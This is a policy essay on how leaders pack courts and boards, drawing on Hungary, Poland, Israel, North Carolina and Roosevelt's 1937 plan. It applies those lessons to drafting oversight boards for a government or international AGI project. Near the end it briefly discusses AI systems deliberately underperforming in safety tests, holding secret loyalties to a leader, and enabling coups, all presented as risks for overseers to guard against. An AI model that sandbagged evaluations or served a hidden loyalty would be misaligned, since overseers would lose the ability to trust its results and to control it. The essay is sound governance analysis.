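A leader can gain a majority on a board with fewer changes by replacing members than by adding or removing them. A leader with three allies on a nine-member board must add four allies (7 of 13) or remove four opponents (3 of 5), but need only replace two opponents with allies (5 of 9), because each replacement takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In general, a leader with *k* allies on a board of *n* must add or remove *n* − 2*k* + 1 members, or replace half that number, rounded up.

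Kosař and Šipulová stress in *Comparative court-packing* (2023) that expanding a court is only one of several ways to pack it, though it dominates the American debate. They write that packing has flourished elsewhere for decades. In 1990 President Carlos Menem enlarged Argentina's Supreme Court from five judges to nine, which immediately gave him four seats to fill. With one ally already on the court, four more would give him a majority. The paper also cites Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary. These cases show that packing is not rare, but they don't show how likely any particular court or board is to face it.

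### Hungary

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010, enough to amend the constitution without other parties' votes. Parliament already elected constitutional judges by a two-thirds vote, but candidates first needed the backing of a committee with one member from each party. In July 2010 Fidesz changed the committee to reflect each party's share of seats, so it could nominate candidates without the opposition's support.

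In 2011 Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15. That summer it elected five judges, four for the new seats and one for a vacancy. A new constitution then lengthened terms from nine years to twelve. By 2013, Fidesz had chosen a majority of the court's judges.

The two-thirds vote needed to elect a judge never changed. It had forced the parties to agree only because no single party held two-thirds of the seats. The old constitution had also required a four-fifths vote to set the procedure for drafting a new one, but repealing that clause took only a two-thirds vote, which Fidesz used to remove it.

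In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party ended Orbán's sixteen years in office. Like Fidesz before it, Tisza won two-thirds of the seats, and it used the power this gave it against Orbán's appointees. Its constitutional amendment of 13 July removed the president and set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. The amendment also excluded people who had spent 12 years in parliament, as taz's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn* explains. This ended the term of Csaba Hende, a former defense minister who had been a Fidesz member of parliament for about 20 years.

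Two weeks later, parliament elected Pál Sonnevend to Hende's seat with 138 of its 199 votes, days after Tisza had named him. Amnesty International complained that a single party had again chosen a judge without consultation, according to ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce. Jako za Orbána, zní kritika*. Four more judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt, had left by 1 September. HírTv's *Toroczkai László* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee then backed only Tisza's five candidates for the next vacancies. Fidesz refused to nominate anyone. If elected, the five candidates and Sonnevend would hold six of the court's fifteen seats.

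The age limit and the ban on long-serving politicians are general rules, but they applied immediately to sitting judges and so worked like dismissals. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls the removals "perilous but necessary". A later party with two-thirds of the seats could use the same method against Tisza's judges.

### Poland

Poland's constitution fixes the Constitutional Tribunal at 15 judges, whom the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects for nine years. The Law and Justice party (PiS) took over the Tribunal after 2015 without changing the number of judges or the length of their terms. Five terms were due to end in late 2015, three before the newly elected Sejm met and two afterwards. In October the outgoing Sejm filled all five seats, including the two that the new Sejm was entitled to fill.

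President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five judges. The new PiS majority elected five of its own, and Duda soon swore them in. On 3 December the Tribunal ruled that the outgoing Sejm had validly filled three of the seats, but those three judges never took office. The constitution fixed the number of seats but provided no reliable way to settle who held them.

The National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges, came next. The constitution reserves 15 of the council's 25 seats for judges but doesn't specify who elects them. Other judges did so until a law of December 2017 gave that power to the Sejm. PiS then ended the sitting members' terms early, which OKO.press' *Ofensywa praworządnościowa. Sędzia SN Zawistowski nowym szefem KRS* (2026) describes as unconstitutional. By then, judges chosen by PiS held a majority on the Tribunal, which could have stopped the change.

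Donald Tusk's coalition replaced the PiS government in December 2023 but lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto, and both presidents since then have been close to PiS. The coalition could not restore the old selection rules, so it waited until the council members' terms ended in May 2026 and then used the PiS law to choose their successors.

Of the 15 judges the Sejm elected, 13 had first won the support of judges' assemblies, according to Dziennik.pl's *Sejm wybrał nowych członków KRS. PiS zbojkotowało głosowanie*. The PiS law requires the list to include at least one candidate from each party group, so PiS and the far-right Confederation got one each. The list received 235 votes and needed 155. PiS boycotted the vote, citing a Tribunal order to postpone it. The new council's chair, Dariusz Zawistowski, had chaired the council from 2015, before PiS replaced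 its members.

The Tribunal has been harder to recover. The Sejm has elected new judges, but not all of them could take office. In June 2026 the new council said that attempts to keep them out threatened their independence. In response, the Tribunal issued an order calling the council's position unlawful (Rzeczpospolita, *Krajowa Rada Sądownictwa o nowych sędziach TK. Trybunał*, 2026). The new majority has also favored its own allies. In September it elected a judge whom Notes from Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026) describes in those terms.

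Judges whom the PiS-era council nominated still hold important posts. In July 2026 President Karol Nawrocki chose one of them, Maria Szczepaniec, to lead the Supreme Court chamber that disciplines judges, according to Harper (2026), in *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists*. Almost three years after the change of government, Poland has a new council but still no agreement on who belongs on the Tribunal or which judges hold valid appointments.

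### Israel

Israel has Basic Laws instead of a single written constitution, and the Knesset, its one-chamber parliament, can amend most of them by simple majority. One Basic Law governs the nine-member Judicial Selection Committee, which used to consist of two ministers, two other members of the Knesset, three Supreme Court justices and two representatives of the Israel Bar Association. Appointments to the Supreme Court needed seven votes, so the three justices could block a candidate by voting together.

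In March 2025, Benjamin Netanyahu's government amended Israel's Basic Law on the judiciary with 67 of the Knesset's 120 votes. The amendment replaced the Bar's representatives on the Judicial Selection Committee with two lawyers, one chosen by the government and one by the opposition. Each Supreme Court appointment would need at least one vote from each political side, but none from the justices. The Times of Israel's *Coalition scored successes in judicial overhaul* explains that after a year of deadlock, each side could pick one justice. A party that wanted a loyalist on the court would have reason to refuse compromise until the year was up.

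The amendment would apply only from the next Knesset. The election of October 2026 left Netanyahu's bloc with 53 seats, the opposition with 48 and two Arab-led parties with 19 (The Indian Express, *Israel election results 2026*, 2026). On 18 November a bill to restore the old committee passed its preliminary reading by 62 votes to 46, with help from the Arab parties (The Jewish Press, *Knesset begins reversing Netanyahu government's judicial and media reforms*, 2026). It had passed its first reading by 1 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates*, 2026) but needs two more. The opposition leader, Gadi Eisenkot, has until about 20 December to form a government. If he fails, Netanyahu may get a chance to form one and could abandon the bill.

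A simple majority can amend this Basic Law, and Netanyahu's coalition used one to change it. Roy Folkman, a lawmaker from Eisenkot's party, defended the repeal by saying that Basic Laws "cannot be amended by a simple majority", although his side hopes to reverse the change with a simple majority too.

The Supreme Court may strike down the 2025 amendment first. All 11 sitting justices heard the case in June 2026, and nine strongly criticized the change. JNS's *Israeli High Court hears petitions against law reshaping judicial selection committee* reports that the government argues judges may not review a Basic Law. The court rejected that argument in January 2024, when it annulled an amendment to a Basic Law for the first time. But this case concerns the justices' own power to choose their successors, so the government could more easily dismiss a ruling as self-interested.

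The dispute has also delayed appointments under the old rules. Justice Minister Yariv Levin did not convene the committee for about a year and a half, until the Supreme Court ordered him to, according to Israel National News' *Supreme Court Order*. More than 50 judicial posts were still empty before the election.

### North Carolina

North Carolina's governor used to appoint all five members of the State Board of Elections, with no more than three from one party. The governor's party therefore controlled the board. After Roy Cooper, a Democrat, won the governorship in 2016, the Republican legislature began trying to change this.

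| Date | Proposed board | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 8 members, half appointed by the governor and half by legislative leaders | A trial court struck it down |
| 2017 | 8 members appointed by the governor from party lists, 4 from each party | The state supreme court struck it down in January 2018 |
| Early 2018 | 9 members, one of them from neither main party | A trial court struck it down |
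| November 2018 | 8 members drawn from legislative leaders' lists, under a constitutional amendment | About 62 percent of voters rejected it |
| 2023 | 8 members appointed by legislative leaders | A trial court struck it down |
| December 2024 | 5 members appointed by the state auditor | In force since May 2025 |

The last change kept the same number of seats and the same party-balance cap. Voters had just elected a Republican auditor, Dave Boliek, and another Democratic governor, Josh Stein. The legislature overrode Cooper's veto in December 2024, weeks before Republicans lost the supermajority they needed to override vetoes on their own.

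A trial court found the transfer unconstitutional, but an appeals court let it take effect. Boliek kept three of the five members and replaced a Democrat and a Republican with two Republicans, according to the names listed in Carolina Journal's *Judge reissues original order in NC election board case*. This changed a 3–2 Democratic majority to a 3–2 Republican one.

On 16 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the transfer of elections board appointments to the state auditor (Saksa, 2026, *North Carolina appellate court OKs Republican lawmakers’ scheme to maintain GOP control*). The judges split 2–1 along party lines. The majority reasoned that legislators had not given the power to themselves (Burris, *GOP 'power grab' as North Carolina court hands elections to far-right auditor*). Governor Stein's lawyer had warned that if voters chose a different auditor, legislators could simply move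 the power again. Lawyers for the legislative leaders replied that which elected official held the power was a policy decision for lawmakers (Carolina Journal, *Appeals Court takes on NC elections board appointments dispute*). In October Stein took the case to the state supreme court (Fowler, 2026, *NC Gov. Hauls Election Board Appointment Fight To Top Court*).

### The US Supreme Court and the 1937 plan

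The US Constitution does not set the size of the Supreme Court. Congress changed it seven times between 1789 and 1869, sometimes for openly political reasons. The 1866 cut kept President Andrew Johnson from filling vacancies, and Congress restored the number to nine after he left office.

In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt, frustrated by rulings against his economic program, proposed adding one Supreme Court justice for every sitting justice over 70, up to six. His party held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee. The Court has stayed at nine seats ever since.

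The defeat of Roosevelt's court-packing plan shows that a norm against packing can hold without a legal bar, even against a popular president with large majorities. But Roosevelt also needed the plan less by then, because the Supreme Court had begun to uphold his laws and one of the justices who opposed him had announced his retirement. A new board would have no comparable tradition to protect it, and legislators might not expect political consequences for changing it.

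### Why an ordinary law cannot protect itself

A legislature usually cannot stop its successor from repealing a law. Both have the same authority, and where their laws conflict, the later one prevails. If Congress required a two-thirds vote to change a board's size, a later Congress could repeal that requirement by simple majority and add seats in the same bill.

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary law, and this normally requires a higher law. In 1932 the Privy Council enforced a New South Wales law that required a referendum before the state's parliament could abolish its upper house. The restriction worked because a British statute obliged that parliament to follow the procedures its own laws had set for such changes. Most drafters need a constitution for this, which is why Germany moved the size and terms of its constitutional court into its constitution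 in 2024.

Fixing a board's size and terms is not enough to protect it. Poland's constitution fixed both for the Constitutional Tribunal, and North Carolina's legislature got what it wanted without changing either. A constitution should also name the appointing authorities, protect sitting members from new eligibility rules, and specify who decides disputes over seats.

A supermajority requirement for amendments is useful only if no party is likely to reach it alone. Electoral systems that give the largest party extra seats make a single-party supermajority more likely, as in Hungary, where Fidesz won its first two-thirds majority with just over half the vote. Requiring a referendum adds a separate obstacle, which stopped North Carolina's legislators in 2018. Sweden requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the two votes.

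Constitutional protection is not realistic for an ordinary US federal board, because an amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Without it, the main obstacles to restructuring the board by statute are the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which a majority can remove, and the president's veto, which offers no protection if the president wants the change.

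### Delay, courts and treaties

Delaying a change until after an election makes it less appealing to the government, which does not know who will benefit. The Israeli amendment is the best example. Nobody has yet used it to appoint a judge, and its opponents now have a chance to repeal it. But Netanyahu's coalition chose to delay the change. A government in a hurry would not, so a constitution has to require the delay.

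Courts can block restructuring only while they remain independent. State courts stopped several of North Carolina's changes, but Republicans won a majority on the state supreme court in the 2022 elections, and that court will now decide the dispute about the auditor. In Poland, PiS took over the constitutional court first, which made every later change easier. A drafter should assign disputes about a board's composition to a court that the government restructuring the board cannot quickly fill.

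International courts are harder to capture, but they often act too late. In 2012 the EU's top court ruled against Hungary for cutting judges' retirement age from 70 to 62. By then many of the senior posts had been filled, and most of the judges who had held them never got them back. When Poland lowered its Supreme Court's retirement age in 2018, the change affected 27 of 72 judges. This time the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the change immediately, and the judges returned to work within months. The speed of the order probably mattered as much as the treaty behind it, and American boards have no similar treaty to protect them.

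### Locking in a captured board

Entrenchment also protects people who gained their seats by capturing the board. A court of fifteen judges with evenly spaced twelve-year terms has an average of five vacancies every four years (15 × 4 ÷ 12). If Tisza had won 60 percent of the seats in 2026, it would have needed more than six years to replace a majority of the court through normal vacancies. In the meantime, Orbán's judges could have struck down its laws.

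Some scholars defend court-packing as a repair. Tom Daly's *Good Court-Packing* (2022) compares Turkey and Argentina. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog post *The Ius ad Bellum and Ius in Bello of Court-Packing*, Daly treats the legitimacy of packing as a matter of degree that depends on how well it fits constitutional democracy and the rule of law. Another post on the blog, *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective*, adds that the stated purpose matters, as does whether the government considered milder options such as term limits.

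Governments that restructure a court or board nearly always claim a good purpose, so it helps to look at who gets the seats. Poland's new council is easier to defend than Hungary's new judges because the Polish government waited for terms to end, chose mostly people whom other judges had endorsed, and left two seats for its opponents, while the Hungarian government ended terms early and filled the seats alone. But the Polish approach took more than two years and has not yet repaired the Tribunal.

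A drafter who can write into a constitution might combine the defenses like this:

> (a) A law that changes the number of seats, the length of terms, eligibility or the appointing authorities takes effect only if the legislature passes it twice, with a general election between the votes.
>
> (b) No such law may shorten a sitting member's term.
>
> (c) New seats open one at a time, at least a year apart.

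Under paragraph (a), Fidesz could not have enlarged the court until after the 2014 election. It won that election too, so the rule would have delayed the enlargement by about three years. Paragraph (b) would have protected Poland's judicial council in 2018, but it would also have protected Hende and Polt in 2026. Shorter terms reduce this problem. If members serve a single term of eight or nine years, every seat on a captured board comes open within a decade, but a government that obeys the clause still cannot replace all the members at once.

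## Drafting a board for a government AGI project

People who propose boards for a government AGI project usually describe what the board should decide in much more detail than who should sit on it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. She recommends a civilian board of technical experts and an act of Congress that would make the board's decisions binding on the project.

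The board would vote on each AI system before the main training run, after it, before the project uses the system internally, and whenever the system gets access to more data, computing power or outside systems. Each time, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is acceptably safe. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. The president or any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but the board would have the final say on whether to resume after a staff halt.

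For appointments, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five members to the Safety Board, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may come from one party, all must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. Her section on the AGI board doesn't specify term lengths, staggering, a removal rule or the size of the supermajority. On a five-member board with at most three members from one party, a three-fifths rule would let one party approve anything on its own, while a two-thirds rule would require four votes, including at least one from outside that party.

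Hastings-Woodhouse wants to limit the board to judging technical safety as far as possible, partly to avoid concentrating power in it. The wider government would keep decisions about the systems' strategic use. A drafter worried about capture should give the board some of those decisions too, especially on military and domestic use.

### Weighted votes for member states

An international project could share control among governments. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, models such a project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that began building a global satellite network in the 1960s. The United States and eight allies would found the project, and other countries and companies could buy shares.

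The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train the most advanced systems themselves, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a system, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

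If every share carries a vote, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other founders together hold 15, so they can supply this only if nearly all of them agree. But the draft treaty does not specify how to count non-voting shares, and the result depends heavily on that.

| Shares included in the total | US share of the votes | Points the US still needs for two-thirds |
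|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the 23 for sale, because companies bought them or nobody has yet | 67.5% | None |
| All except those 23 and the 10 for countries in good standing | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases, only the founders' separate vote restrains the United States. The note's main proposal includes that vote, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Under that wording, the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone. A drafter should put both requirements in the treaty and calculate the two-thirds from all 100 shares, whoever owns them.

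The project's board would consist of representatives of countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. The note sets no terms or removal rules for them, so each government could presumably replace its own representative at any time. This design does more to protect the project from control by a single country than to protect each country from its own leader.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals with that second danger, warning that a leader could make AI systems loyal only to himself and so no longer need soldiers or officials to cooperate. The report advises governments to avoid a single centralized project unless other risks require one, and to build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. Its summary of recommendations covers audits, access and rules for the AI systems, but not how to appoint the people who oversee them.

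### Bills and official bodies in 2026

In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on advanced AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* shows that its other three leaders also hold posts in the administration. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force has 120 days to send recommendations to the president and his chief of staff. Congress has not authorized it. A president could use such a group to coordinate an AGI project, but it would be unlikely to check his power.

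Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further in the other direction. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban systems that match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, which would probably rule out an AGI project. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban with advice from a board of experts, but the summary does not say who would appoint them. Advanced AI development would also have to pause until the agency was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A president who left the agency's posts empty would therefore prolong the pause, whereas empty seats on the Federal Election Commission help the people it regulates.

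The bipartisan Frontier Act relies on individual officials. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in an emergency. The president could fire either official.

Other proposals would create temporary commissions or committees. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for a bipartisan commission that would first report within six months. She lists the kinds of people who should join, including committee leaders, former officials and independent experts, but does not say who should choose them. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, and Senator Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint committee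 of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Van Hollen lost the 1 December contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

| Proposal or body | Who chooses the members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board | President and Senate, if it follows the nuclear boards | Not specified |
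| Intelsat for AGI | Member governments, presumably | Not specified |
| Super Intelligence Force | President | None reported; 120 days to report |
| Advisory board in the Sanders–Casar bill | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary |
| Baird's commission | Not specified | First report within six months |
| The 2026 bill for a commission on AI and jobs | Mostly party leaders in Congress and the members they choose | 13 months to report |

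Only the last of these clearly divides appointments between the parties, and that commission would study jobs, not oversee a project.

The next Congress might be unusually willing to limit a president. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That is about 60 percent of the House, and in Lewis's data, Congress seems to begin insulating agencies from a president of the other party at roughly that level. But the president can veto any bill, and his current policy rules out even mandatory licensing of new AI models before release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new AI laws uncertain under divided government.

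### Draft one, an illustration under present US law

*Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president fire board members who hold executive power, and the Appointments Clause keeps congressional leaders from choosing them. The first draft therefore assigns inspection to a separate body from the board that makes decisions.

> (a) The president appoints the six members of the operating board with the Senate's consent and may remove them. No more than three may belong to the same party.
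>
> (b) The project needs the board's permission to train a more capable system, use a system for a new purpose or change whose orders a system obeys. Permission requires four votes and expires after six months.
>
> (c) If the board has fewer than four members for 30 days, all permissions expire.
>
> (d) The inspection body has nine members. In each chamber of Congress, the leaders of the two largest parties appoint two each. Those eight elect the ninth with at least six votes.
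>
> (e) The eight serve single eight-year terms, one of which ends each year. Each seat stays with the party whose leader first filled it.
>
> (f) Any three inspectors may open an inquiry. Inspectors may visit project sites, question staff, test systems and report to Congress, but may not issue orders.

The last sentence of (e) corrects a problem that staggering creates. Suppose the law gave two seats to the speaker of the House and two to the minority leader. A Democratic speaker and a Republican minority leader each fill their two seats, and Republicans then win the House. When one of the speaker's seats opens, the new Republican speaker fills it, and Republicans hold three of the four seats. Attaching each seat to a party keeps the balance, although the statute would need another rule for a party that collapses.

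Paragraph (f) lets either party's inspectors start an inquiry without the other's consent, because access that depends on a single chair is easy to lose. In November 2026, for example, the House Intelligence Committee's chairman kept the committee out of interviews with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to a statement from Representative Jim Himes listed in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

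The inspectors would still depend on Congress if the project refused them entry, because they could not sue to enforce the law themselves. A committee would have to issue a subpoena, and the majority party controls most committees. If the president's party held both chambers, it could ignore the refusal.

Congress could fund the project for six months at a time and vote on further funding after reading each of the inspectors' reports. If either chamber refused, the project would run out of money. Congress should not make funding depend on the inspectors' approval, since that would give their reports legal effect and could make the inspectors officers of the United States.

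### Draft two, an illustration for a constitution or treaty

The second draft assumes a constitution that lets several authorities make binding appointments. A treaty could do the same if it specified which country's president, legislature and courts, or which international bodies, would make the appointments.

> (a) The board has nine members. The president, the legislature and the highest court choose three each, and nobody else may refuse their choices. (b) Of the legislature's three members, its two largest parties choose one each, and the full legislature chooses the third by a two-thirds vote. If it has not done so within 60 days, the third member is chosen by public draw among names from a scientific academy. The court chooses its members by a vote of all its judges. (c) Members serve one nine-year term. One term ends each year, and the three authorities take turns choosing the new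 member. (d) When an authority chooses a member, it also names an alternate, who serves the rest of the term if the member leaves early. (e) Only the highest court may remove a member, and only for serious misconduct.

Each authority fills one seat every three years, so a president who serves four years chooses one or two members, and one who serves eight chooses two or three. The first nine members would draw lots for terms of one to nine years.

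### Six votes or seven

Suppose a faction captures one or two of draft two's three groups, so that their members always vote together, and the other members want to stop the faction. It has three votes if it captures one group and six if it captures two.

| | Six votes needed | Seven votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One captured group | Can neither authorize nor block | Can block |
| Two captured groups | Can authorize and block | Can block but not authorize |
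| Chance that the faction can authorize, if it has an independent 30% chance of capturing each group | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| Chance that it can block | 21.6% | 65.7% |

No threshold prevents both kinds of abuse. Requiring seven votes stops two captured groups from authorizing something on their own, but it also lets one captured group block action, because the other two have only six votes. The choice between six and seven therefore depends on whether a wrongful approval or a wrongful refusal would do more harm.

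A drafter could also require six votes, including at least one from each group. Two captured groups would still need a vote from the third, and one captured group could still block a decision. But an honest board could act despite three dissenters, unless all three came from the same group, while a seven-vote rule allows only two. This rule seems better than a plain seven-vote rule unless the drafter wants broad agreement for its own sake.

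All these results assume a full board. With a six-vote threshold, one empty seat outside the captured group leaves only five independent members, which gives the captured group a veto. The alternates in paragraph (d) therefore matter almost as much as the threshold.

### What stops and what continues

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for consequential or irreversible ones. A statute or treaty also has to say what happens when a vote fails. For draft two, the rules might be:

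| Decision | Votes needed | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Train a more capable system, or begin military or domestic security use | 7 | It does not begin |
| Change whose orders the systems obey | 7 | The old instructions stay |
| Renew permission for a system already in use | 6 | Training and most uses stop; listed essential services may run for another 90 days |
| Order a 14-day emergency stop | 4 | The system runs until its permission ends |
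| Restart after those 14 days | 5 | The system stays off |
| Guard the systems, fix security flaws, pay staff and keep records | None | The work continues |

Stopping the project takes four or five votes, so one captured group could neither stop it alone nor prevent others from stopping it. Essential services are an exception because a hospital or power grid might by then rely on an AI system, and a sudden shutdown could cause harm. The list of these services should be short, and the board should agree on it in advance.

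Keeping the old instructions after a failed vote is safe only if those instructions were acceptable. If a leader wrote them before the board existed, this rule would protect that leader's version. The founding board should therefore have to approve the first instructions by seven votes before any system runs.

### Testing the drafts

The greatest weakness of draft one is that the president can fire board members. He could dismiss all six members of the operating board the day after they renewed a permission. Without paragraph (c), the project could then do everything already permitted for almost six months with no board. Paragraph (c) reduces this to about 30 days, although a president might challenge it in court as a penalty for using his removal power. He could also keep his own party's three members and one frightened or friendly outsider, and fire the other two. The inspectors could report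 this, and they would be harder for him to remove because he did not appoint them, but he could still order the project to shut them out.

Under draft two, the president cannot lawfully fire anyone, but a leader who controls the data centers might ignore the board. To guard against a similar danger, Forethought's international plan would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the data centers down. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. A national board could adapt this by giving each member part of a key. This would make the voting rule harder to ignore, but it would also make the members and their keys targets for spies and kidnappers.

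Under draft one, vacancies can stop the project, which hurts a president who wants it to continue. They do not restrain a president who prefers to close it, but he could probably do that anyway. If a party leader refuses to appoint anyone to the inspection body, the same party's leader in the other chamber should be able to fill the seat after 30 days. Under draft two, alternates fill seats that open early, and paragraph (b) covers the legislature's third seat. The drafter would still need to set a deadline for the president and the court to make their appointments, after which the outgoing member could stay until the successor arrives.

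A mass resignation would affect the two drafts' boards differently. If the three opposition members of draft one's operating board quit in protest, paragraph (c) would stop the project within 30 days unless the president found a fourth member. With a friendly Senate, he might replace one of them with a more obedient outsider. Under draft two, the alternates would step in and the balance between the authorities would stay the same. If the alternates also resigned, leaving a whole group empty, the remaining six members could still make decisions that require six votes, if they all agreed, but not those that require seven.

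An ordinary act of Congress could defeat draft one by adding a seventh seat and raising the party cap to four. Draft two would have to fix both the number of seats and the thresholds in the constitution or treaty. If it fixed only the thresholds, a president who controlled the three executive seats and got three more would have six of the twelve votes, enough to win every six-vote decision alone. If the threshold were two-thirds of all seats instead, he would need eight.

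### Where AI strains these rules

Staggered terms are designed on the assumption that several years will pass before a board makes its most important decisions. In the more extreme of two scenarios that Forethought considers, political leaders believe that AI software could become 100,000 times more efficient within one year. Under draft two, one of the board's nine members would be replaced in that time. This would help against a leader who came to power after the board began work and had little time to change it. But staggering would be nearly useless against whoever chose the founding members, so the founding appointments need at least as much protection as later ones.

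Secrecy narrows the choice of members, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that many or even most employees of AI companies might already work for the project. She also cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and those who had were more likely to take the risk seriously. Whoever defines "expert" can therefore bias the board without changing its party balance. A test based on publications in machine learning would favor a different view of the danger than a test based on knowledge of catastrophic risks. The definition should admit people who meet either test.

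Security clearances create a similar problem if the executive can use them to keep out opposition appointees. Draft two could send clearance decisions to a panel of judges, with a deadline. Draft one could give inspectors access by virtue of their office, as members of Congress have, but the president might contest this.

Members would also depend on the project for most of what they knew. AI systems might deliberately underperform in safety tests, and Forethought's report on coups warns that secret loyalties would be especially hard to find if the project were technically far ahead of its overseers. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board the same access to data centers, information and staff that on-site contractors have. She also suggests that the team estimating the project's risks could use the project's own AI systems, if the board approved. That might improve the estimates, but a system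 secretly loyal to a leader would be helping to assess the danger it posed. Inspectors need their own computers and technical staff, and should compare results from AI systems built by different organizations.

Finally, parties usually accept limits on their own power because they fear losing office. Forethought's report on coups argues that a successful coup leader could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. A party that expected control of the project to raise its chance of holding power later to 90 percent would refuse insulation, even at the higher threshold of 80 percent that applied when defeat was dangerous. The report recommends building agreement now, while even powerful leaders do not know who would benefit from a coup. That seems right, but the agreement would have to include physical safeguards or separate institutions that the eventual winner could not quickly undo.

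### The danger of a slow or split board

Some people would see both drafts as reckless because they could cause delay. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* If a rival government is close behind and less careful, a board that argues for months may let it take the lead without making anyone safer. Forethought accepts that an international project could be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, and that it might therefore fall behind or make mistakes that let AI systems escape human control.

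How much review delays matter depends on the project's lead over its rivals. Suppose the board takes three weeks at each of Hastings-Woodhouse's four checkpoints. Reviews would then take 12 weeks for each new system, or 24 weeks a year if the project builds two. The project could tolerate this with a two-year lead, but the first system's reviews alone would use up nearly all of a three-month lead. The real delay would be shorter if engineers could do other work during a review, but longer if board members demanded more tests.

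A nine-member board may also be too slow to prevent an accident. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that researchers cannot rule out an AI system improving itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Individual staff members and the president, as well as the board, should therefore be able to halt a system briefly. Someone might abuse that power to sabotage the project, but requiring senior approval to extend a halt beyond an hour would limit the damage.

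Approvals are harder to speed up without weakening the board. One option is a deadline, such as 21 days, after which members must vote on the evidence they have. If the vote fails, the project should not begin the new activity, because automatic approval would reward anyone who withheld information until the deadline. A board that is split over a real danger may be right to stop the project even when a rival is advancing, since the rival's progress doesn't reduce that danger. The case for speed is strongest when the disputed step is defensive, such as repairing a security flaw or protecting power stations from an AI-driven attack. Draft two lets security repairs go ahead without a vote, and the board could add other defensive uses to its list of essential services.

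A board that is too strict may also tempt a leader to work around it. A president who could not get seven votes might start a second project in another agency and call it research. The board's authority should therefore cover any government training run above a stated amount of computation, whatever the project is called. Forethought's draft treaty starts with a threshold of 10²⁷ computing operations and lets the organization revise it. In a national law, raising the limit should take seven votes. Otherwise, a leader who lacked seven votes could escape the board's oversight by getting it to raise the limit.
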